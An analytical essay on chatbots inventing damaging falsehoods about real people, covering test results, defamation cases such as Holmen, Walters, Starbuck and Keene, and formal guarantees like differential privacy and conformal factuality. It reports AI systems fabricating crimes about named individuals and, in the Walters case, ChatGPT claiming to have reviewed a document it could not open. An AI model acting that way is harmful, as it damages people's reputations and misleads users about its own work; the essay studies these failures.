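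The rate for occupations also depended on the prompt. It rose from 17.0 to 25.7 per cent when the prompt included a warning that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, and to 29.3 per cent when it included the offer of a bonus for specific answers. It fell to zero when the prompt included a statement that the person was not the celebrity, or when the researchers replaced the name with a placeholder.

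In a separate test, Wang and Song gave the models only a name, told them not to guess, and asked whether they knew a real person by that name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered yes for 5 per cent of the made-up names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 14 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 20 per cent. Some of these answers may be correct, because the researchers screened out only the names of fairly prominent people. The result is still worrying for Maren, because a model that wrongly treats her as someone it knows may be less likely to abstain.

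### What the tests leave out

No test here asks about real private individuals. Researchers would need each person's help to find out which claims are false, and publishing the results could spread the falsehoods. Using invented people avoids both problems, but researchers then can't check whether a model confuses people with their relatives or namesakes.

Like the theorems on hallucination, the scores don't account for how damaging an error is. A model could halve its error rate by making fewer harmless mistakes while falsely accusing people of crimes as often as before.

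The prompts are neutral or flattering, and none assumes that someone did something wrong. A worried neighbour or suspicious employer is likely to ask questions that do. Wang and Song found that one sentence in a prompt can raise the rate of unsupported answers by more than 12 percentage points.

Averages hide differences between people. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the occupations of musicians 26.5 per cent of the time and those of film and television personalities 13.9 per cent. An average of 1 per cent could mean that everyone faces a 1 per cent risk, or that one person in 100 gets a false story in every answer.

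### A test standard for each person

A standard that protected Maren would need to limit the chance of a damaging falsehood for each person separately. Suppose it allows at most one such answer in 1,000 to the question "Who is Maren Oskeld?" If a tester collects 2,995 independent answers and finds no damaging falsehood, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

The tester could instead ask about 2,995 different people once each. If all the answers were clean, the tester could conclude that the *average* rate is below one in 1,000, but one person in 1,500 could still be accused in every answer. To account for differences between people, the tester could run the full test on 299 people chosen at random from a population. If all of them passed, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of that population would pass.

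That comes to about 900,000 answers for one question. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, so answers of 100 tokens would cost about $3,600, plus the cost of any reasoning. Checking them would be harder, because if a model did it and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless answers, people would have to review about 9,000 false alarms.

The tester would also have to decide what counts as damaging, and to count hedged accusations as well as confident ones. The questions would have to include leading ones that mention details such as the person's job and town. The test should use the chatbot as the public uses it, including its web search and memory if it has them. A pass would apply only to the questions in the test and to that version of the system, so the developer would have to repeat the test after each update.

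## Reported cases of false claims about real people

No published test measures how often public chatbots make damaging false claims about named private people, so the evidence comes from complaints and lawsuits. In every case below, the chatbot's claims are false or the person they describe disputes them. Most of the details come from one side's filings, and in two of the lawsuits no court has yet examined the evidence.

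### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian father of three sons who has never been in the public eye or accused of a crime. He asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy organisation filed for him with Norway's data protection authority, ChatGPT answered with a false story in which two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020. In the story, a court convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

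Some details in the story were true. Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and noyb describes the gap between their ages as "eerily similar" to the one in the story, though it blacked out the exact figure in the public copy. He had supplied none of these details in his question, which contained only his name.

Holmen's town and family may have appeared in the model's training data. He is not famous, but a club's website or a local newspaper could have mentioned them, and nobody outside OpenAI can search the data for his name.

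The model may also have inferred some of these details. The name is plainly Norwegian, and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model generating a Norwegian setting would produce it fairly often. But the number of sons he has can't be inferred from his name.

Luck could explain the correct details in the false story about Holmen, even though such a close match is unlikely for any one person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model with no information about a man like him picks the right town 10 per cent of the time, the right number of sons 5 per cent of the time, and about the right age gap 30 per cent of the time. It would get all three right in about one story out of 667. If 2,000 people each received a false story about themselves, about three of the stories would match this well, and those three people would be the most likely to complain.

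Some versions of ChatGPT can also draw on a user's earlier conversations, and noyb does not say whether that was possible here.

OpenAI could learn more by asking the same version of the model the same question several hundred times. If the model had learned the details, Trondheim and the three sons would keep appearing even when the rest of the story changed, whereas the town and family would also vary if the match was luck. Without such a test or a search of the training data, nobody can say which explanation is right.

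Differential privacy (DP) would have affected only the true details, and only if they came from a few records about Holmen. In that case, DP training would probably have hidden them, and ChatGPT might have set the murders in Bergen and given him two daughters. That would have helped a little, because a neighbour would find the story easier to believe with the right town and the right number of sons. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* quotes Holmen's fear that somebody could read the story and believe it. But the false murder conviction didn't come from a record about him, unless somebody had already published that lie, and there is no sign that anybody had. DP doesn't prevent false claims that a model could produce without any records about the person.

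Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine. It based its argument on the accuracy principle in the EU's data protection law.

The complaint names OpenAI's American company because noyb wanted Norway to decide the case. The group argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation, and that OpenAI had probably opened it to benefit from the Irish regulator's "protection by inaction". The case went to Ireland anyway. In October 2026, about nineteen months after noyb filed the complaint, Jansen and Meyerdierks reported in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the case, but they did not mention a decision.

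The story has stopped appearing. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, noyb says this is because ChatGPT searches the web when somebody asks about a person. Holmen and noyb still worry that the model retains false information about him. That is possible, but the model may not contain a stored sentence that could be removed. A model that makes up a conviction when it lacks information could make up a different one if the search failed.

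### Criminals by association

A chatbot falsely said that Mark Lemley, an American law professor who writes about trade secrets, had misappropriated trade secrets. heise online reports a similar case, in which ChatGPT described a journalist who had covered the courts for many years as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he wrote about.

Neither man was obscure. The training data probably contained many documents in which each man's name appeared near words such as "misappropriation" or "convicted". Each document may have been accurate, but a model asked about a person's history can still reproduce those words with the person in the wrong role.

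These cases differ from Holmen's because the material for the accusation came from records about the person. A model that had never seen Lemley's name would have had little reason to connect it with trade secrets, so the baseline probability of this claim may be very low. DP should be strongest here, but with ordinary units of privacy it still fails because the association comes from too many records. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound no longer limits the claim's probability once about a dozen records mention him.

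If the developer treated everything about Lemley as one record, DP would keep the probability of the accusation close to its low baseline, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn that he is a law professor. DP would not protect the court reporter if the model tended to attribute criminal histories to people it had learned little about.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State over an investigation. ChatGPT falsely answered that the foundation was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

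OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out the conversation from the company's logs. It is a party's account, but it shows how the claim developed:

1. Riehl pasted parts of the legal complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary.
2. He opened a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links.
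3. He entered the link again. This time ChatGPT apologised, stated that it had reviewed the document, and described embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer.
4. He asked whether it could read the document and entered the link once more. ChatGPT answered yes and named Walters as the defendant.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT wrote one.

The version he used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection and had little training data on events after 2021. It could use only the text of the link, which included the foundation's web address and the word "Complaint". Walters was a spokesman for the foundation, so the training data probably linked the two names, and embezzlement is a common accusation when an organisation sues its own treasurer. The model seems to have written a typical complaint instead of the real one. The same system did not make this mistake when it was given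 the real text.

Differentially private training would not have prevented the false claim that Walters embezzled from the foundation. He hosts two nationally syndicated shows and has published hundreds of articles, which is far too many records for the guarantee to hide his link with the foundation. The embezzlement allegation came from lawsuits about other people.

The next day Riehl and Walters both entered the same prompts, and neither received the false claim. OpenAI used this in its defence, but two attempts are weak evidence that the claim was rare. If ChatGPT made the claim in 30 per cent of such conversations, there would still be a 49 per cent chance that neither attempt produced it.

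Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises her three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, and OpenAI had warned him several times about errors.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure on gun rights he also had to prove *actual malice*, which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.
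- Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it.

Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent in itself. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge replied that such a rule would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been.

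Much of the ruling depends on who read the false claim. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew Walters well and had the real complaint, but he testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files the public couldn't see. An employer who reads a false claim about Maren Oskeld, the imaginary pharmacist, would have much less reason to doubt it.

As a private person, Maren would normally have to prove negligence rather than actual malice, and if she lost a job she could show harm. But she might still fail to prove negligence. The judge accepted unchallenged expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors, and according to Goldman's blog, a company of OpenAI's size in effect sets the industry standard that courts then apply to it. According to the same blog, lawsuits of this kind have no future if disclaimers are enough to prevent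 liability.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. According to Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025), Google's AI products had spread lies about him for nearly two years. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements from August to October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for assault, a shooting, and harassment of an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says that all 22 are false, and Google does not contend that any is true. The court has not decided whether Google is responsible for them, because Adams assumed his allegations were true only for the purpose of that ruling.

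The details suggest that the model invented most of these stories. In different versions, the accusers were several women, at least eight women, a nanny, and women in the music industry. A model copying a rumour would be more likely to repeat the same version. Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI cited sources that did not exist.

The claim that Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which Google's AI allegedly made on four separate days, may have a different origin. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Meta chatbot had made the same false claim, and that Starbuck sued Meta about six months before he sued Google, then dropped the Meta case. Both companies might have collected the same false web page, or both models might associate conservative activists with the riot. The claim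 could also have come from news reports about the Meta suit, which by August 2025 had mentioned Starbuck and the riot together to say that the accusation was false. A model that learned from these reports, or looked them up, could have repeated the accusation without the denial.

DP training would limit the Capitol claim if it came from one or two web pages in the training data. It would not help if the claim came from dozens of news reports or a web search, and it would not limit the stories the model made up.

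Two of Starbuck's most striking allegations come from the chatbot's own answers to questions. Its answers put the number of users who had received its false statements about him at 2,843,917, and attributed those statements to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accused of constantly misrepresenting the truth. Adams let both allegations stand because, at this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible.

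Neither output is good evidence. A language model generates a number about its own users the same way it generates a claim that someone was convicted of a crime, and unless Google had connected it to usage records, it had no data to base the number on. The same applies to its explanation of why Google built it as it did.

Starbuck's evidence that he warned Google is stronger. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him about the problem. He wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. If Google's staff knew about the false claims and could have stopped them, that would support a finding of actual malice. Adams does not know what the letters contained, because neither side gave them to the court.

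Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams found that it did not fit this case. The Georgia court decided Walters after both sides had gathered evidence, including the warnings that Riehl saw. In Delaware, Google had not yet shown which warnings its users received. Delaware law also does not require a reader to have believed the statement. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

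The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Starbuck could still lose. The Georgia court refused to dismiss Walters's suit in January 2024 but ruled against him sixteen months later.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative whose story is dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026. Keene alleges that in May 2025 an Overview falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Another Overview allegedly added that he had murdered three women.

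The source of the false claim about Keene is easier to guess than in Starbuck's case. *Black Bird* is about Keene's time undercover in a prison, where he befriended a suspected serial killer. Articles about the series often describe both men in the same paragraph, and the system probably attributed the other man's prison sentence to Keene.

DP training would not prevent that. If the system misread a page it had just looked up, the mistake involved text outside the training data. If it relied on what the model had learned, the many articles about a popular series would be far more records than the guarantee can hide. If those articles are accurate, there is no false record whose influence DP could limit.

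Keene says that he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error in its AI. He alleges that the false claims continued. An Overview in June 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina, and others in July and September described him as a drug and gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". Keene denies that he ever sold guns or was a kingpin.

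According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact. In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed because the two sides dispute whether a disclaimer appeared. Keene, like Walters, must prove actual malice, so his complaints to Google are central to his case. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true, and Bot Mutiny found no response from Google to the amended complaint.

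A shared name can cause the same kind of mix-up. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* covers lawsuits of this type, including Battle v. Microsoft, whose plaintiff complained that Bing had confused him with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. Even if the mistake had arisen in training, the terrorist's records would not count as the plaintiff's under DP.

| Person | Probable source of the false claim | Would DP training have prevented it? |
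|---|---|---|
| Holmen | Crime stories about other people, attached to his name | No, though it might have hidden the true details |
| Lemley and the court reporter | Their own writing about wrongdoing | Only if everything about the person counted as one record |
| Walters | A typical lawsuit, written in place of one the model could not open | No |
| Starbuck | Mostly composed by the model, perhaps partly repeated | Only for a falsehood found in very few records |
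| Keene | Another man's sentence | No |
| Battle | A near-namesake's conviction | No |

### How common such claims are

In Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, law professor Eugene Volokh counted the two cases as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts. The total has probably grown since, but even a complete list of lawsuits would be a very poor measure of how often chatbots make false accusations.

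People can complain only about false claims they hear of. Holmen found the claim about him by asking a chatbot about himself, and Walters learned of the one about him through a friend. Someone who loses a job offer because an employer asked a chatbot about them may never find out why. One published complaint from Norway, which has about 5.5 million people, therefore doesn't show how common such claims are, since the chatbot could be making damaging false claims about one Norwegian in a million or one in a hundred.

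The people who sue are also unusual. Walters, Starbuck and Keene all have an audience and some reason to want publicity. OpenAI's lawyers quoted messages in which Walters celebrated the attention his case brought him. Chatbots are trained on plenty of text about such people, so their cases mostly show models mixing up what they have learned. Holmen's case is the only one here about someone who, like Maren, has almost no public record.

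The filings often omit the question that produced the claim. Adams's list gives the date and content of each statement about Starbuck but not what the user had typed, and Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the chatbot's supposed admission of bias. Without the question, a reader cannot tell whether an ordinary user would have seen the same answer. Holmen's complaint includes the exact question, which was neutral.

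A single answer does not show how often a model would repeat a false claim. Starbuck and Keene allege that false claims recurred for months, whereas Walters and Riehl could not reproduce theirs the next day.

These cases also don't compare chatbots trained with and without DP, since no developer has disclosed using DP to train the models involved. Whether DP would have helped has to be inferred from its definition and the likely source of each claim. Discovery in Starbuck's case could provide better evidence for some of this if Google has to produce records of what users asked, what its AI answered, and which documents about him were in the training data.

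## Other formal guarantees and what they would limit

To protect someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a guarantee would have to put a ceiling on the chance that a chatbot accuses him of a crime he did not commit. Call this chance the person's *fabrication risk*:

fabrication risk = Pr(an answer contains a false and damaging claim about the person)

The probability is for a finished system and a stated set of prompts, and it covers both the choice of prompt and the random sampling of tokens. It depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. Suppose a chatbot accuses Maren Oskeld, the imaginary pharmacist, in one of 10,000 answers to neutral questions and in 30 per cent of answers to questions about a scandal. If one question in 100 is about the scandal, her risk per answer rises from 0.01 to about 0.31 per cent. The set should leave out requests for fiction, because a user who asks for a false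 story about Maren will probably get one.

Differential privacy (DP) sets no absolute ceiling on the risk of fabrication, because it limits that risk only in proportion to the baseline probability. Researchers have proposed other guarantees, which limit what people can infer, what a model can copy, or how often it is wrong. A simple way to test these guarantees is to imagine a program that ignores its data and makes up an accusation against whoever the user asks about in 30 per cent of its answers. If the program satisfies a guarantee, that guarantee does not limit fabrication risk.

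### Limits on what people can infer

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish* (2014), created a framework that lets experts in a field such as medicine build a privacy definition for their own data. The experts choose three things:

- a list of *secrets*, which are statements to protect, such as "Bob has cancer", the example in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026)
- pairs of secrets that cannot both be true, such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob does not have cancer", where an attacker should not be able to tell which one is true
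- a set of probability distributions that describe how the data might have arisen, including how one person's data depend on another's

A program M satisfies the definition with budget ε if, for every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂, every distribution θ under which both are possible, and every output ω,

Pr(M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ)

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ swapped. DP compares two fixed datasets, whereas here the data are random too, as *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) points out. According to *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), DP is the special case in which the pairs are neighbouring databases and the set contains every possible distribution. Other choices can protect Maren better than DP does. If the distributions include the link between her health and her brother's, for example, the definition limits what his records reveal about her.

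Suppose the two secrets are "a court convicted Maren of forging prescriptions" and "no court did". The random accuser makes the claim in 30 per cent of its answers in both cases. Because the two probabilities are equal, the program satisfies the definition with ε = 0, the best possible score.

The inequality can require false accusations. Suppose a chatbot mentions the conviction in 95 per cent of its answers when it is real. At ε = 1, it must make the same claim in at least 35 per cent of its answers when Maren is innocent. Otherwise the claim would reveal too much about people who really have a conviction. The coin-flipping survey that Dwork and Roth use to explain DP works the same way, since some innocent people say "yes" because of a coin, so a "yes" does not prove guilt. A chatbot can also satisfy the inequality by never mentioning convictions, which is much better for Maren, but the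 definition allows either approach.

A related approach compares what somebody believes about a person before and after seeing an output. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, call a program ν-inferentially private if, for any two possible values of a person's data, no output can multiply the odds between them by more than e^ν:

(odds after the output) ≤ e^ν · (odds before the output)

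Ghosh and Kleinberg ask how much of this protection DP provides. If people's data are independent of each other, DP with budget ε gives ν = ε. If a woman has an identical twin whose data always match hers, ν can be 2ε, and in a database of n clones it can be nε. For cases in between, Ghosh and Kleinberg measure how strongly everybody else's data influence one person's. If these influences add up to at most 1 − d for every person, ν is at most 2ε/d. If they add up to at most one half, for example, ν is at most 4ε. As the sum approaches 1, the ratio of ν to ε can grow without limit.

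The formal definition of this kind of comparison assumes a reader who updates by Bayes' law, and it does not measure the opinion of an employer who reads a false accusation. Bayes' law multiplies the odds that Maren is guilty by the probability of the output if she is guilty, divided by its probability if she is innocent. The random accuser accuses her with probability 0.3 in either case, so the odds stay the same and ν = 0.

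A real employer doesn't know how often the chatbot accuses innocent people. Suppose the employer initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Maren has such a conviction, and believes the chatbot would mention a real one 95 per cent of the time and make one up only once in 1,000 answers. After reading the accusation, the employer should put the chance of a conviction at about 49 per cent. The harm comes from the employer's mistaken trust in the chatbot, which inferential privacy does not take into account.

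Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, use a measure that covers every possible guess about a secret. The *pointwise maximal leakage* of an output is the largest increase it can cause in an attacker's chance of correctly guessing any attribute of the secret. They show that this equals

leakage of y = ln max over x of [Pr(secret = x | y) ÷ Pr(secret = x)]

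where y is the output and x runs over the possible values of the secret. The measure allows for an attacker with any outside information, which is the kind of attacker that defeats Dalenius's standard in Dwork and Naor's theorem. Saeidian and colleagues argue that limits on inference are still possible if a system may reveal properties that hold for the population as a whole, and has to hide only what is specific to the actual data.

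Suppose again that the chance Maren has a conviction is 1 in 1,000 before anybody asks the chatbot. If a perfectly accurate system reports that she has one, the chance becomes 1, and the leakage is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The random accuser leaves the chance at 1 in 1,000, so its leakage is ln 1, or 0. By this measure, the accurate system is a serious threat to Maren's privacy and the random accuser is harmless, even though it slanders people.

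All three definitions fail because an output reveals nothing about a person if its probability doesn't depend on the truth about them. A real chatbot's outputs may depend on the truth a little, for example if it accuses guilty people more often than innocent ones. The definitions would then limit the difference between the two accusation rates, but the rate for innocent people could still be high.

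Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) say in *Inferential or Differential* that they are concerned with information that is "accurate about the individual". They criticise DP because noisy statistics can still support such inferences. In their example, 99 of the 100 women in Alice's postcode have HIV. Neither removing Alice's record nor adding noise does much to change the conclusion that she probably has it.

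Their remedy sets a maximum probability with which an attacker may infer each sensitive value, and the maximum can be lower for more sensitive values. This is closer to a limit on fabrication risk, because it caps the probability itself rather than the change in it. But the cap can spread suspicion to people to whom the value doesn't apply. In one of their tables, the publisher groups two women and lists the group's diseases, cancer and HIV, without showing who has which. A reader who knows that Alice is in the group can be only 50 per cent sure that she has HIV, but the other woman, who has cancer, is now equally suspected of having it.

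### Comparison with a model that lacked access

Copyright law faces a similar question of cause. In the US, an author who sues for copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a definition called *near access-freeness*. For each copyrighted work C, it compares the model with a "safe" model that was trained without access to C. In its stricter version, a model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such C, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from the safe model. For any set of outputs V, this gives

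Pr(model's output is in V) ≤ 2^k · Pr(safe model's output is in V)

Here V could contain every text substantially similar to C. The number k is in bits, so k = 10 allows a factor of 1,024.

Vyas and colleagues list several differences between their definition and DP. Theirs covers only what the model writes, so a model that stores its entire training data could satisfy it, provided it never writes out the protected works. A leak of a few bits can be a serious breach of privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright. Developers can also meet the definition without adding noise. They split the data in two so that each protected work is in only one part, train a model on each part, and use both models to build the final one.

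The limit is useful for copyright because the baseline is normally tiny. If a model that has never seen a certain paragraph would write it by accident with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, then with k = 20 the probability is still at most 2⁻¹⁸⁰. The baseline for a false accusation can be much higher, because an accusation needs only a few words and many different wordings do the same damage. If a model without access to any text about Maren would accuse her in 30 per cent of its answers, a k of two bits already puts the limit above 100 per cent.

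The random accuser has k = 0, because it behaves the same with or without access to Maren's records. The two-model method would not help her either. Both parts of the data would contain news reports about pharmacists and forged prescriptions, so both models could attach the same story to her name.

Vyas and colleagues discuss a case where the baseline is high because a user pastes the protected text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so the definition allows this. They consider that reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. The comparison doesn't extend to a worried neighbour who asks about a scandal at Maren's pharmacy, because the neighbour has not written the accusation that appears in the answer.

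Near access-freeness has gaps even for copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy it and still enable users to copy a work word for word. The definition guarantees protection for a single prompt that does not depend on the training data, but not for a long series of prompts.

The definition leaves open how to build the safe model, so a developer could use one that never makes damaging false claims about anyone, for example because it declines to discuss private people. The right-hand side of the inequality would then be zero, and so would the fabrication risk. This would be a real guarantee for Maren, but it would no longer concern access, and the developer would have to solve the original problem first to build the safe model.

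### A limit on wrong answers

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a limit on how often a system is wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to text by deleting the claims in which a model has too little confidence. A developer who wants at most 5 per cent of answers to contain a false claim could proceed as follows:

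1. Collect 99 questions of the kind that users ask, and have the model answer each one.
2. Have a language model split each answer into separate claims, and have people label every claim as true or false.
3. Give every claim a confidence score. The best method in Mohri and Hashimoto's tests was to have the model answer the question five more times and count how many of those answers contain the claim.
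4. For each labelled answer, find the lowest threshold that makes it clean. If the only false claim has a score of 2, the threshold has to be above 2.
5. Sort the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and pick the 95th. In general, with n examples and an error limit α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
6. When a user asks a new question, have the model answer it, delete every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and rewrite the remaining claims as a text. If nothing remains, the system abstains.

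The new question also has a lowest threshold that would remove every false claim from its answer, although nobody knows what it is. If the question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than the 95th, in which case the filtered answer contains no false claim. This holds for any model and any scoring method, but a poor scoring method raises the filter's threshold, so the filter deletes more true claims.

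Unlike the definitions above, this one limits falsehoods directly. The random accuser exceeds the 5 per cent limit, because nearly 30 per cent of its answers contain a false claim. Damaging false claims count towards that limit too.

In tests on 50 biographies written by GPT-4, the filter raised the share that were error-free from about 25 to about 80 per cent and kept about half of the claims. From the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it deleted a birth date, a birthplace and three award nominations, and kept the material on his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

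The filter's result for the name John Estes is less reassuring. GPT-4 had listed four men with that name, including a politician and an American football player, but the filtered answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. An employer who asked about another John Estes would get a correct biography of the musician instead.

Deleting claims one at a time can also damage someone. Mohri and Hashimoto's procedure assumes that a text is correct if each of its claims is correct. Suppose an answer includes the claims that police questioned Maren about missing morphine and cleared her a week later. If the filter deletes only the second claim, every remaining claim is true, but the answer is much more damaging to her.

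A related problem arises in mathematical and logical reasoning, where a step makes sense only if the earlier ones are present. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to whole chains of steps. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), judging claims separately is enough for biographies but fails for reasoning, and the extension requires knowing how the steps depend on each other, which may be impossible in practice. The morphine example suggests that biographies can need this kind of check too. But a rule that keeps a claim only together with the claims that support it would still not help Maren, because the statement that the police cleared her is not a premise of the statement that they questioned her.

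### Who receives the errors

A limit of 5 per cent over a million answers allows 50,000 answers with false claims, and it does not restrict who they are about. Suppose 100,000 of the million questions concern little-known people. Each row of the table meets the limit exactly.

| How the 50,000 errors fall | Error rate for well-known people | Error rate for little-known people |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 5% | 5% |
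| Mostly on little-known people | 1% | 41% |
| Only on little-known people | 0% | 50% |

If only 50,000 of the questions concerned little-known people, every answer about them could contain a false claim.

Real filters distribute errors unevenly. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and grouped them by how many views each page received in January 2023. With a single threshold for everyone, filtered answers were substantially less reliable for people with less-viewed pages, who are probably rare in the training data.

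The usual response is to set the limit separately for each group. In the simplest version, the developer sorts the labelled examples by group and runs the procedure within each one, which gives little-known people their own, higher threshold. Cherian and colleagues used a more general method that also handles overlapping groups. It met the target however popular a page was, by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. This is better for Maren, since a shorter answer is unlikely to lose her a job.

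Their experiment allowed up to three false claims in each biography, because confidence scores were a poor guide to the truth and a stricter rule would have deleted too much. They note that such a guarantee may suit tasks where an error does little harm, such as holiday recommendations. In a biography, one of the three false claims could be that the person was convicted of murder.

Groups also have to match the people who need protection. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested 8,541 people in 77 overlapping subgroups formed from attributes such as sex. Standard methods met their target error rate almost exactly over the whole collection, but within subgroups they missed it by up to 10 percentage points on average. Methods that account for the subgroups reduced these gaps but did not remove them. Everyone in the test had an entry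 in Wikidata, a public database, so the results are weak evidence about people like Maren, who has none.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also enforces the limit separately for each group and warns that a filter can meet it while keeping very few claims.

Treating each person as a group would be better still. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual prompt is impossible with a finite number of examples unless the developer makes strong assumptions. In conformal factuality, the smallest error limit that n labelled answers can enforce without deleting everything is 1/(n + 1). A 5 per cent limit for Maren alone would therefore need at least 19 labelled answers about her, and a limit of one in 1,000 would need at least 999. Somebody would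 have to label as many answers again for every other person users might ask about.

A strict limit also depends heavily on the worst examples. With 999 labelled answers and a limit of one in 1,000, the procedure picks the highest of the 999 thresholds. If a single false claim in those answers also appeared in all five of the extra answers, it has the highest possible score, so the threshold has to be above that score and the system deletes every claim about everyone. This can realistically happen, because models repeat some of their fabrications, as Ramesh and Pruthi found.

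Cherian and colleagues offer two extensions that could focus the limit on serious falsehoods. The first allows any measure of harm that is zero for an empty answer and never falls when the system adds a claim. The number of false and damaging claims about a person meets both conditions, so a developer could allow harmless errors but require that, for each group, at most one answer in 1,000 contains a false and damaging claim. This would limit fabrication risk averaged over the people in a group. The second extension lets the error limit vary with the question, and they mention setting a stricter limit where the stakes are high.

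All of these methods assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. Cherian and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail when users' behaviour changes over time. A developer who calibrates the filter on neutral requests for biographies has no guarantee for questions about a scandal. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so as more people ask about Maren, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will receive a false claim.

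### Points off for wrong answers

Developers can also change what they reward. Most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a *confidence target*, t, in each test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

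p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The best policy is therefore to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the target. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the middle case, but their formula gives 3.) Some examinations for people have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

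Artificial Analysis's net score subtracts 1 point per mistake. A model that maximises it should therefore answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz but much too low for a criminal accusation.

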